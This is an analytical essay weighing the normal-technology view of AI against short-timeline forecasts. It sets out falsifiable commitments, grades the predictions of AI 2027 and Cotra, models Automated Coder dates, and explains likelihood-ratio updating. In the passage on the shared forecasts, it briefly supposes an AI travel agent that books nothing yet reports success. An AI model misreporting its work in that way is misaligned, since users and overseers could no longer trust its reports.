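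An economic break would be hard to hide. Employers would know if AI had replaced millions of their workers, and no company could secretly earn a tenth of American GDP. If a break means a sudden change in output or employment, the main obstacle to seeing it would be the delay in publishing statistics.

Public data are less likely to show a break in research inside the companies, where better algorithms can substitute for new chips. If algorithmic efficiency began to grow tenfold a year instead of threefold, a company's data centers and electricity bills would look the same. The acceleration would probably become visible once the company sold more products based on its better models or ordered more chips to take advantage of them. That could take several months, or a year if the company released little.

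Competition should shorten the delay between building a model and releasing it, since a company that withholds its best model risks losing customers to a rival that releases a similar one. But a company might accept those losses if the model was worth more for internal research than as a product. The faster AI improved itself, the stronger this reason to withhold it would be.

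## What have proponents of the normal-technology view committed to in advance?

Better data from inside AI companies would not settle the argument if people could explain away any result. Narayanan and Kapoor have made that harder by stating, in several places since April 2025, what would count against their view. Their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives no probabilities and describes only what they consider the median outcome, but they intended its predictions as a test of whether AI was behaving like a normal technology.

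Proponents of the normal-technology view made their firmest commitment in a joint essay in Asterisk, dated November 12, 2025. They accept that their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful" if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade (by late 2035). They also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a footnote to their guide of September 9, 2025 that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI [recursive self-improvement] is achieved". They added that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale", because the parts of their account depend on one another. One clear failure should therefore lower confidence in the rest.

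### Dates and measures

Few of the proponents' statements include both a date and a way to measure the result. The table lists those that include both first, then those with only a date, those with only a measure, and those with neither.

| Statement | Source | Date | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general personal assistant that works out of the box would be "a big shift" | Cotra and Narayanan, April 2025 | 2025 or 2026 | Whether people such as Narayanan want to use it |
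| People will outperform AI in many jobs | Asterisk, November 2025 | Until at least 2075 | A count of such jobs, though "many" has no number |
| Strong AGI would mean the view had failed | Asterisk, November 2025 | Late 2035 | None agreed |
| The world in 2027 will look much as it did in 2025 | Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025 | 2027 | None |
| AI will not clearly beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events | Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025 | None | Forecasting scores |
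| AI will not clearly beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests | Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025 | None | Persuasion experiments |
| Broad deference to AI inside AI companies would change Narayanan's views | Cotra and Narayanan, April 2025 | None | Company logs and surveys |
| A real-world skill learned almost entirely in a laboratory would be convincing | Cotra and Narayanan, April 2025 | None | Success at the task, such as driving |
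| Recursive self-improvement would make the view more likely to be wrong | Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025 | None | None agreed |
| No laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work | Narayanan, July 2026 | None | None |

The personal assistant has the nearest deadline, the end of December 2026. Narayanan said that when GPT-4 came out, many people expected such assistants within a week. Half a dozen obstacles prevented that, including cost, unreliability and malicious instructions hidden in web pages. If developers overcame them all within a year or two, even for one application, he would significantly change his assessment. He did not say how often the assistant would have to succeed, so people could still disagree about whether developers had built one.

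Narayanan's own measurements suggest that reliability has improved slowly. In his July 2026 keynote, he described tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. An agent that always succeeds on the same 70 tasks out of 100 and an agent that has a 70% chance on each attempt at any task are both 70% accurate. An employer can safely give the first agent its 70 tasks, but the second has less than a 3% chance of doing any given task correctly ten times in a row. If reliability began to rise as fast as accuracy, one of Narayanan's main explanations for slow adoption would weaken.

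He also proposed a rule that critics could test now. He argued that, for the time being, an agent can have at most two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and running without a person. Utah's acne-prescribing pilot fits the rule because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments. A hospital that successfully let a general-purpose agent prescribe any drug without review would contradict the rule.

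The forecasting prediction can be tested fairly only if researchers decide in advance which tools people may use. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained teams with simple software already forecast almost as accurately as the available information allows, so extra computation helps much less than in chess. Researchers could check this by giving AI and people the same questions about elections and comparing their errors. But Narayanan and Kapoor also count AI among the tools that improve human ability. If the human team may consult the AI, the AI can outperform the team only when people make its forecasts worse.

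More evidence has appeared on deference to AI inside AI companies than on any other condition. In 2025, Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine AI systems reaching the level of a team leader, making purchasing decisions and moving significant amounts of money. He said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. Anthropic has since reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, but people still supervised and approved that work. On the public evidence, the condition is therefore closer to being met than it was, but still unmet. Chan and colleagues propose a survey of high-stakes decisions, which would be a good way to track it.

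One of the essay's central predictions, that slow adoption "will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks", has neither a date nor a measure. Until supporters and critics agree on which uses count as high-consequence, both can claim that data on doctors support their view. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply from the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

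### Would the test come too late?

Narayanan and Kapoor's most definite condition for their view failing depends on strong AGI, which they treat as a property of a system and its environment together. Suppose a company builds a model in 2030 that beats the best human experts on every available test. By their definition, it might still not be strong AGI, because it has not yet shown that it can do those experts' jobs in real organizations. Their view fails if the model then takes over those jobs within a year, but survives if that takes until 2040. Either way, the condition would not have warned governments in 2030. In the faster case, everyone would already be living through the transition by the time the view failed.

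Narayanan and Kapoor also say that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more skeptical of the normal-technology view, and that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological". The blog post *On different worldviews* describes the view as closer to a null hypothesis than a position. Researchers often reject null hypotheses, but they can do so only after someone has decided which result would be improbable enough.

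In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the automation of AI research would increase gradually, with no single moment at which recursive self-improvement arrives. The AI Futures Project agrees, because its own forecast is a smooth curve that becomes extremely steep. To separate the two views, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to say how fast an increase would count against theirs. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related objection that impacts may well arrive gradually at first, and that this would not show that AI is continuous with past technologies.

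In the 2025 conversation, Cotra feared that companies would use AI almost entirely to speed up their own research, so that outsiders would see little change for several years and then a great deal at once. Narayanan replied that the impact on the rest of the world would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies". If he is wrong, the ordinary evidence for his view, such as slow adoption and modest economic effects, would look the same as if he were right until shortly before the sudden change.

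### Their reply and STABL's plans

Narayanan accepts that his claim about the speed of AI is too broad for a yes-or-no forecasting question, but he does not think this makes it untestable. He told Cotra that if a danger arrived without warning, the most likely reason would be that people had not measured the right things. He also argues that without the assumption that change will be continuous enough to observe, people can justify costly precautions against almost anything, including aliens landing tomorrow.

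Proponents also reply that the theory makes predictions about individual fields, which people can test long before strong AGI. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a system for evaluating AI agents, into an early-warning system that would identify when agents became capable enough to transform a particular field. Such a finding would put the theory to a stricter test, because lack of ability could no longer explain slow adoption there. For example, if evaluators established that agents could reliably keep a company's accounts, the theory would fail in accounting if most accounting firms reorganized around agents within a year, and pass if the change took 15 years.

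The proponents' field-by-field test is a good one, and much better than waiting for strong AGI. But it needs a time limit, such as five years between proof that AI can do a field's work and the reorganization of that work, and proponents have not given one.

On November 10, 2026, Kapoor and colleagues announced the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a nonprofit to do more of this measurement. Its first research question is how to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. It plans to do this by repeating open-ended trials with better models and better supporting software. The founders doubt the forecasts of explosive progress but still want the trials to give early warning.

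Narayanan had described the design in July. The team gives an agent a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem from a paper that researchers have written but not yet released. The agent cannot find the answer online, and the researchers who spent months on the problem can judge the agent's work. In the first published trials, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

The design deals well with two common faults of AI tests, leaked answers and shallow grading. It is also slow and expensive, so the samples will probably be small. If reviewers rejected all 20 papers in a sample, the agents' true success rate could be as high as about 15%. Even at a 5% rate, a company that ran a thousand agents would get 50 good papers, although its staff would have to find them among 950 bad ones. The judges may also favor the approach they took themselves.

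It is unclear what a good result would change. If reviewers accepted a third of the agents' papers in 2027, that would refute the claim that AI cannot do open-ended research, but Narayanan could still maintain that AI's economic effects will take decades. STABL could make its trials more informative by publishing, before the next round, the acceptance rate that would lead its founders to expect faster effects outside the laboratory. In November 2025, the two groups behind the Asterisk essay said they were working on joint metrics to distinguish between the futures they predict. Thresholds agreed by both groups would be even more informative.

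### What changed between 2025 and late 2026

The largest change concerns recursive self-improvement. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the AI community was "nowhere close" to it. They did not consider it a crux, because improving a system's design could not remove the obstacles outside it, and they said their account would hold even if AI improved itself. Ten months later, Narayanan said recursive self-improvement, a possibility they had conceded in a footnote, was achievable in the laboratory. He gave it as an example of a discontinuity that could end the framework's usefulness. By November it was the first item on STABL's research agenda.

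He narrowed the concession at the same time. In his keynote, he distinguishes recursive self-improvement from humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argues that none of the four implies another. He points out that "recursive self-improvement" could mean a program that tries many small changes and keeps the ones that work, which he compares to software that has existed for years. At the other extreme, it could mean AI that replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI. He expects near-term self-improvement to improve mostly qualities that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency.

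These distinctions make the view clearer but harder to refute. Anthropic's doubled pace of progress falls between his two extremes, as would most of what a company might announce in the next few years. Unless he says which point on that range would count against the theory, he could accept almost any announcement without revising it.

His use of "AGI" has shifted in a similar way. In July 2026 he agreed that AGI is already here in one sense, because today's models could transform the economy once people have dealt with reliability, regulation and the other barriers. He still thinks humanlike AI is a very long way off. A company's announcement that it has built AGI would therefore be relevant to the 2035 condition only if the company meant strong AGI.

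Narayanan's expectations about timing have barely changed. He still expects economic transformation to take a couple of decades, and said in July that the reorganization of work has not really begun. The title of his October interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), echoes the original essay's argument that AI's effects depend on the power to change one's surroundings, not on intelligence as such. Keeping this timeline after a year in which AI solved famous mathematical problems is consistent with what he and Kapoor said in advance, since they predicted slow effects, not slow progress. But they have had to concede more about what AI might do inside a laboratory, and their case for slow effects now depends more on the barriers outside it.

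### Other gradualists' numbers

Some people who expect gradual change have been more specific. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040, talks with Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil puts the probability of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

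Erdil gave the explosion a 20% chance, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. If it happens, Kokotajlo will have given it at least 2.5 times the probability that Erdil did. Two years without an explosion would be only modest evidence for Erdil's view, because he gave that outcome at least 1.6 times the probability that Kokotajlo did. Erdil has also made checkable predictions for 2027. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online game store, and that can control robots to do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed.

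Forecasts described as "gradual" can differ by more than a generation. Full automation in 2040 would confirm Erdil's forecast but refute Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will keep an advantage over AI in many jobs until 2075.

Economists have also given figures. Acemoglu's ten-year productivity estimate is specific enough that data could prove it badly wrong. Moll and Ho have the most to lose. Official statistics will settle their bet against 15% growth, so no one will have to agree on what AGI means.

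## What did short-timeline forecasters predict, and how have they fared?

People who expect a fast transition have published more dated forecasts than their critics, so their record is easier to check. *AI 2027* made the most detailed predictions, but it was never its authors' median forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of them suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning events had roughly a one-in-five chance of moving at least that fast. Progress somewhat slower than the scenario would be consistent with the team's views, but progress at a small fraction of its speed would count against them.

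### How *AI 2027*'s predictions turned out

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion in late 2025, $55 billion in 2026 | About $20 billion, then $81 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025, $2.5 trillion in 2026 | $500 billion in October 2025, then above $1.4 trillion |
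| Length of coding task AI completes 80% of the time | About three working weeks by the end of 2026 | Less than 27 hours for public models |
| Speedup of AI software research | 1.9x by the end of 2026 | Far behind in 2025, possibly ahead by November 2026 |
| China's AI projects | Consolidated by mid-2026 | No sign of this by August |

(The time-horizon prediction comes from the model behind the scenario. METR's figure of 27 hours is for a 50% success rate, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter.)

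Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that the scenario's quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace through the end of 2025. Most of the scenario's descriptions of that year were accurate, including its prediction that personal-assistant agents would struggle to find users. Lifland and Kokotajlo had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now put the lead at no more than two months.

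Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the estimate had risen to 70–90% by August 2026. Their largest error was expecting AI to become a much bigger public issue, when the survey they used for grading showed no change. They had also expected China's government to concentrate the country's AI effort, and they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025.

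Some of the rise from 65% may come from a change in what they graded. They dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, which included the SWE-bench miss, and for computing power in late 2025. Dropping the benchmarks would raise the average, but dropping computing power, which had grown mostly as predicted, would probably lower it.

### What a pace score measures

A pace of 1x means progress matched the scenario, and 0.5x means it was half as fast. Suppose the scenario has a test score rising steadily from 40 to 60 over a year, but the real score rises from 40 to only 52. The scenario reached 52 after about seven months, so 12 months of real progress equaled about seven months of progress in the scenario, a pace of 0.6x.

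In the scenario, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after about 32 months, in December 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo got a similar date, then moved it to mid-2028 because they expected growth in training compute and staff to slow.

The average depends heavily on how the graders combine the measures. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. When every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category before combining the categories, which gave 58–66%. For example, if all seven computing predictions scored 100% and the other eight, spread over four categories, scored 50%, counting predictions equally would give 73%, while counting categories equally would give 60%. Lifland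 and Kokotajlo chose the method that made their own forecast look worse, which is some reason to trust the grading.

The result also depends on which forecast is the baseline. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

Steve Newman, who considers the speedup of AI research the most important indicator, objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction. The pace for the research speedup itself was only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that this number was low because the team had started from too high an estimate, not because the speedup had grown so slowly. The team lowered its estimate for early 2025 because METR found that AI slowed experienced developers down, a result that the AI Futures Project points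 out came out after the scenario.

For example, suppose forecasters think the speedup is 1.2x and predict it will be 1.5x a year later. They then learn that it was 1.05x at the start and has reached 1.25x. The true gain of 0.2 is two-thirds of the predicted 0.3. But if they measure from their mistaken starting estimate, the gain is only 0.05, or 17% of the prediction.

Kokotajlo also pointed out that revenue is closely related to real-world usefulness and had by then exceeded the prediction. These are good replies, but Newman's objection still applies to the average. *AI 2027* expects a break because AI speeds up AI research, so being on schedule for data centers can't make up for being behind on that speedup.

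### When would an Automated Coder arrive?

The AI Futures Project's forecasts center on a milestone it calls the Automated Coder: AI for which a leading lab would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In August it adopted a simple way to estimate the date from the uplift AI gives programmers. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the model tracks uplift minus one and assumes that it grows exponentially:

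*t* = *d* × log₂((*F* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Here *t* is the number of months until the Automated Coder, *d* is the doubling time in months, *U* is today's uplift and *F* is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives. Kokotajlo's median inputs were 5 months for *d*, 2x for *U* and 20x for *F*. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Uplift would pass 3x after five months, 5x after ten, 9x after 15 and 17x after 20. Changing one input at a time gives the following dates, counted from mid-August 2026.

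| Input changed | Months needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |
| Current uplift of 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| Automated Coder at 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The values for current uplift roughly cover the range of evidence, from METR's developer trials to Anthropic's staff survey. If uplift minus one is half as large today as assumed, the result is delayed by only one doubling time, so large errors in current uplift affect the forecast less than one might expect.

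Kokotajlo based the doubling time partly on surveys in which Anthropic employees' reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. That implies a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 months after correcting for an unusually strong model at the end of the period. Employees probably overestimate their uplift, but this would distort the doubling time only if the bias had grown. Kokotajlo settled on five months partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

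The assumption of exponential growth is harder to defend near the milestone. By Amdahl's law, if AI did its share of the coding instantly, an uplift of 2x would leave people with half of the original work, and 20x would leave them with 5%. The model therefore assumes that AI will take over the last tasks, which are the hardest to automate, as readily as the earlier ones. In the team's fuller model, growth speeds up as the milestone approaches because the model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task.

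The project uses two other methods. One relies on revenue. The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold with every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters extend this trend to the level of revenue they would expect from a company that had just built an Automated Coder. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers, and the forecasters expect revenue growth to slow.

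The other method, which the project used first, extrapolates METR's time horizon. Its weakness is that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which uses a model with eight parameters, found that changing one of the 33 parameters in the project's model could move the date from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether the time horizon's doublings get faster.

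Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because one person chose the inputs for all three, and the team acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced its choices.

### The November 2026 revision

The team's dates have moved in both directions. (The milestones in this table differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.)

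| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion is 2028 |
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo sees a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
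| November 2026 | All the authors think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

The forecast moved later in December partly because the forecasters lowered their estimate of how much AI would speed up research before full automation, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed much of that delay.

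Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the November revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* mainly in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. They define a Superhuman AI Researcher as roughly AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

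They calculate that AI now makes Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which puts it five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The 1.7 figure is consistent with AI accounting for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. If training compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, as Cotra assumes, algorithmic progress is now 2.4 times as fast as it was. *AI 2027* had predicted 1.9 times by the end of 2026.

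The conclusion depends on METR's guess about AI's share. If the share is 44%, as Tadepalli's argument about computing power for experiments suggests, the overall speedup from AI is about 1.4x and the algorithmic speedup is about 1.8x. Anthropic would then be roughly on the scenario's schedule, but that would still be a large change from the slow start in 2025.

If METR's estimate is right, the revision also exposed a failure of the team's own model, which had predicted slower progress. In August, less than three months earlier, even the version with Kokotajlo's inputs had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7x by November.

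Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. That date deserves little weight, because the model had just failed and only a few of its runs matched the estimate. Simpler extrapolations of trends in research skill, automation and uplift mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

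In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting and thought others should have revised their dates months earlier.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published numerical forecasts for the end of the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. With a few weeks left in the year, they look accurate.

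| Measure | Median forecast | 20th to 80th percentile | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | Up to 27 hours |
| Top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | Not given | 166 in October |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | $60–300 billion | About $131 billion, without xAI |

Cotra's correction to her time-horizon forecast made it less accurate. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she called her January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. METR's new tasks are harder and its estimates are uncertain, so the comparison is imperfect. But the latest estimate is well below 100 hours, even with a generous allowance for error.

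Cotra also named five tasks that AI would probably still be unable to do by the end of 2026, and expected to be right about four of them. One was writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. OpenAI's proofs of famous conjectures clearly showed that prediction to be wrong. Another was organizing a wedding for 100 guests, which requires much more back-and-forth with people and is harder to check.

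Cotra gave low probabilities to more extreme outcomes, including 10% to nearly full automation of AI research. Her test was whether the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and see progress slow by less than a quarter. METR found in October that Anthropic's AI still needed people for the most important parts of model training, so AI has almost certainly not passed that test. This is weak evidence against Cotra's wider views, because she had thought such automation unlikely.

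### What Anthropic and OpenAI predicted

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work on their own for days or weeks. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt took this to mean that AI should be able to automate AI research almost completely, along with most remote scientific work and most remote white-collar jobs. The prediction will have failed if AI obviously can't do these things by the start of July 2027.

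Greenblatt wrote this in late 2025 and put the chance of success at about 6%. To avoid waiting until 2027, he also worked out what would probably have to happen before then.

| Date | Speedup of research engineers | Work AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8x | Engineering tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5x | Tasks that take many months |
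| December 2026 | Much higher | All research engineering |
| February 2027 | Much higher | All AI research |

Greenblatt suggested halving METR's time horizon to estimate the length of real engineering tasks that AI can do inside a company. Halving Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon gives six hours, close to the one-day milestone for March. Halving the latest horizon of 27 hours gives 13.5 hours, less than two working days, but the scheduled milestone for September was many months. Unreleased models may do better, though they would have to be far ahead of released ones to reach it.

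The reported speedups, however, are ahead of the schedule. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at 4x in March and informally at about 12x by autumn. If these reports are accurate, engineers can become much faster without AI completing months of work unaided. The prediction is further behind schedule if the reports are inflated. Greenblatt was also too cautious, since the trend he relied on implied a time horizon of only 16 hours by the end of 2026.

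Anthropic has not endorsed this schedule, so missing a step does not refute its prediction. But a related forecast by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has already failed. He expected AI to write 90% of code by September 2025 and thought it might write essentially all of it by about March 2026. Even at Anthropic, the share reported for May 2026 was only "more than 80%". However, Amodei's description of powerful AI included proving unsolved theorems, which AI has since done on a scale few people expected.

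OpenAI set itself an easier target. The Information reports that Sam Altman said in October 2025 that the company would have an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had succeeded "according to our measurements". OpenAI both defined the goal and judged the result, and its definition of an intern doesn't require a particular success rate.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. They did much better at checking training runs. An AI intern that can complete some tasks lasting several days may still fail most short ones, and a company could reasonably find it useful anyway. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information in July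 that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the system as a way for researchers to run many bounded pieces of work in parallel. OpenAI therefore seems to have met a modest version of its goal on time. The automated researcher it plans for March 2028 would be a much better test, especially if the company published the required success rate beforehand.

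### Wagers and the next deadlines

Bets avoid some of this ambiguity when the two sides agree on the evidence in advance. The two main public bets are about explosive growth. They run until the end of 2033 and until 2043, and nobody has won either. Both are poor tests of forecasts for 2027, because AI could automate AI research that year and still take a decade to transform the economy.

A bet on AI research itself is harder to arrange. A reader of Cotra's forecasts offered to stake up to $10,000 against short timelines, but did not name an event that would settle the bet. Payment is another problem, because someone who expects AI to bring catastrophe or enormous wealth has little reason to value winnings collected afterwards. One solution is for the skeptic to pay first. The skeptic could, for example, pay $10,000 now and receive $25,000 at the start of 2029 if no Superhuman AI Researcher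 existed by then.

The next predictions to come due are Anthropic's, in July 2027 on Greenblatt's reading, and the AI Futures Project's, at the end of 2027. The project's forecast doesn't apply if AI development is deliberately slowed, and this exemption could make the forecast impossible to judge, because AI companies are already discussing limits on development. A six-month pause at every leading lab would clearly qualify, but a few postponed releases would not, since researchers could keep using the models internally. The forecasters could prevent this problem by stating now how large a slowdown would excuse a missed prediction.

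## Why do many near-term observations fit both futures?

In July 2025, Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*, Sayash Kapoor, and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop on automating AI research, hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. People from both camps looked there for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought the wider groups together and wrote the first draft of their joint Asterisk essay.

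Many near-term observations fit both futures partly because some forecasters now expect strong AGI later than they did. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than their estimates when they published *AI 2027*. They could therefore agree with Narayanan and Kapoor, though "only barely", that the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025.

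That agreement has probably ended. The *AI 2027* group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and Patel reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Participants in a second workshop would clearly disagree about the near future, but mostly about events inside AI companies.

### The shared forecasts a year later

The *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor all thought it possible that, by 2027 or 2028, a single AI system would match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. This looks on course, since METR and Anthropic have both struggled to keep their tests hard enough. But a forecast that something is possible is hard to prove wrong. They also disagree about what perfect scores would mean. *AI 2027* treats RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems, as important evidence of how close AI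 is to automating research. Narayanan and Kapoor think such tests are a poor measure of the job.

They also agreed that they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time, but an AI might get lost on the website, book nothing and report success. Narayanan measured slow gains in reliability, which suggests the forecast is still reasonable. The *AI 2027* team thinks developers will probably fix these faults within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. A failed booking in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence about who is right, but one in 2036 would be stronger evidence.

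The forecast that has fared worst is that in early 2029 "AIs will not be able to independently discover new science". They can already do so in mathematics. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) says that language models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no help from a mathematician.

Someone could defend the forecast by reading "independently" strictly. Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. People can also still decide which mathematics is worth doing, as Braverman (2026) discusses in a guest post, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*. This defense is weaker for OpenAI's results because most of them needed only a single prompt, although people had chosen the problems.

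Another defense is that a proof is not "new science". Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, quotes a declaration by almost 5,000 mathematicians that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. Lin (2026), in *Intelligence as Infrastructure*, thinks machines now do mathematics better than anyone who has ever lived, but adds that many experimental scientists feel very differently about AI.

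On an ordinary reading, proving a famous conjecture from one prompt is an independent discovery, so the forecast has failed for mathematics, more than two years early. It could still hold for laboratory science. Both groups made this mistake, but it probably counts somewhat more against the normal-technology side, because as late as July 2026 Narayanan thought language models were "nowhere close" to the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. The proofs are much weaker evidence about how fast the economy will change, which is the main subject of his theory.

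The essay ended with a promise of joint metrics for telling the two futures apart. The groups do not appear to have published any by early December 2026. The nearest substitute is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which two of the workshop's organizers co-wrote, with nobody from *AI 2027*. The team gave agents six days and $3,000 in model credits for each of two research questions. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who had already studied these questions scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

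Even this result fits both views. The agents stopped with more than half their credits unspent and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Someone who expects fast progress can see this as a bad habit that training will soon correct, while a skeptic can see it as a lack of judgment that more engineering practice won't fix.

### How far an observation should move a belief

To apply a likelihood ratio to a result like this, an observer converts a probability into odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts back:

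new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if a transition is coming / chance if AI is normal)

An observer who gives a discontinuous transition a 20% chance starts with odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The table shows how two observations would change those odds.

| Chance if a transition is coming | Chance if AI is normal | Likelihood ratio | Belief if it happens | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
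| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 22% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 79% | 15% |

The top row could describe another year of rising benchmark scores. Both sides expect this, so seeing it barely changes the odds, but a year without progress would nearly halve the observer's belief in a transition. The bottom row could describe several consecutive company trials in which each new model speeds up research enough to sustain the acceleration. That would be strong evidence, but in this example it has only a 30% chance of appearing even if a transition is coming, so not seeing it lowers the belief only to 15%.

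People can agree on what happened and still disagree about how much more likely it was if AI is departing from the normal pattern than if it isn't. If a skeptic thinks the trial results have a 20% chance in a normal future, instead of 2%, the ratio of the two likelihoods falls from 15 to 1.5, and the estimated probability of a departure rises only to 27%.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI performs, and some readers took it as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. Narayanan responded that delegating tasks, automating them, automating a whole process and making faster progress are different things, and that none of them amounts to recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion. He expects that even automating 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would cause no discontinuity, because people would still do the essential work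 that falls between tasks and that nobody can specify precisely. In his view, high automation is therefore nearly as likely if AI is a normal technology as if it isn't.

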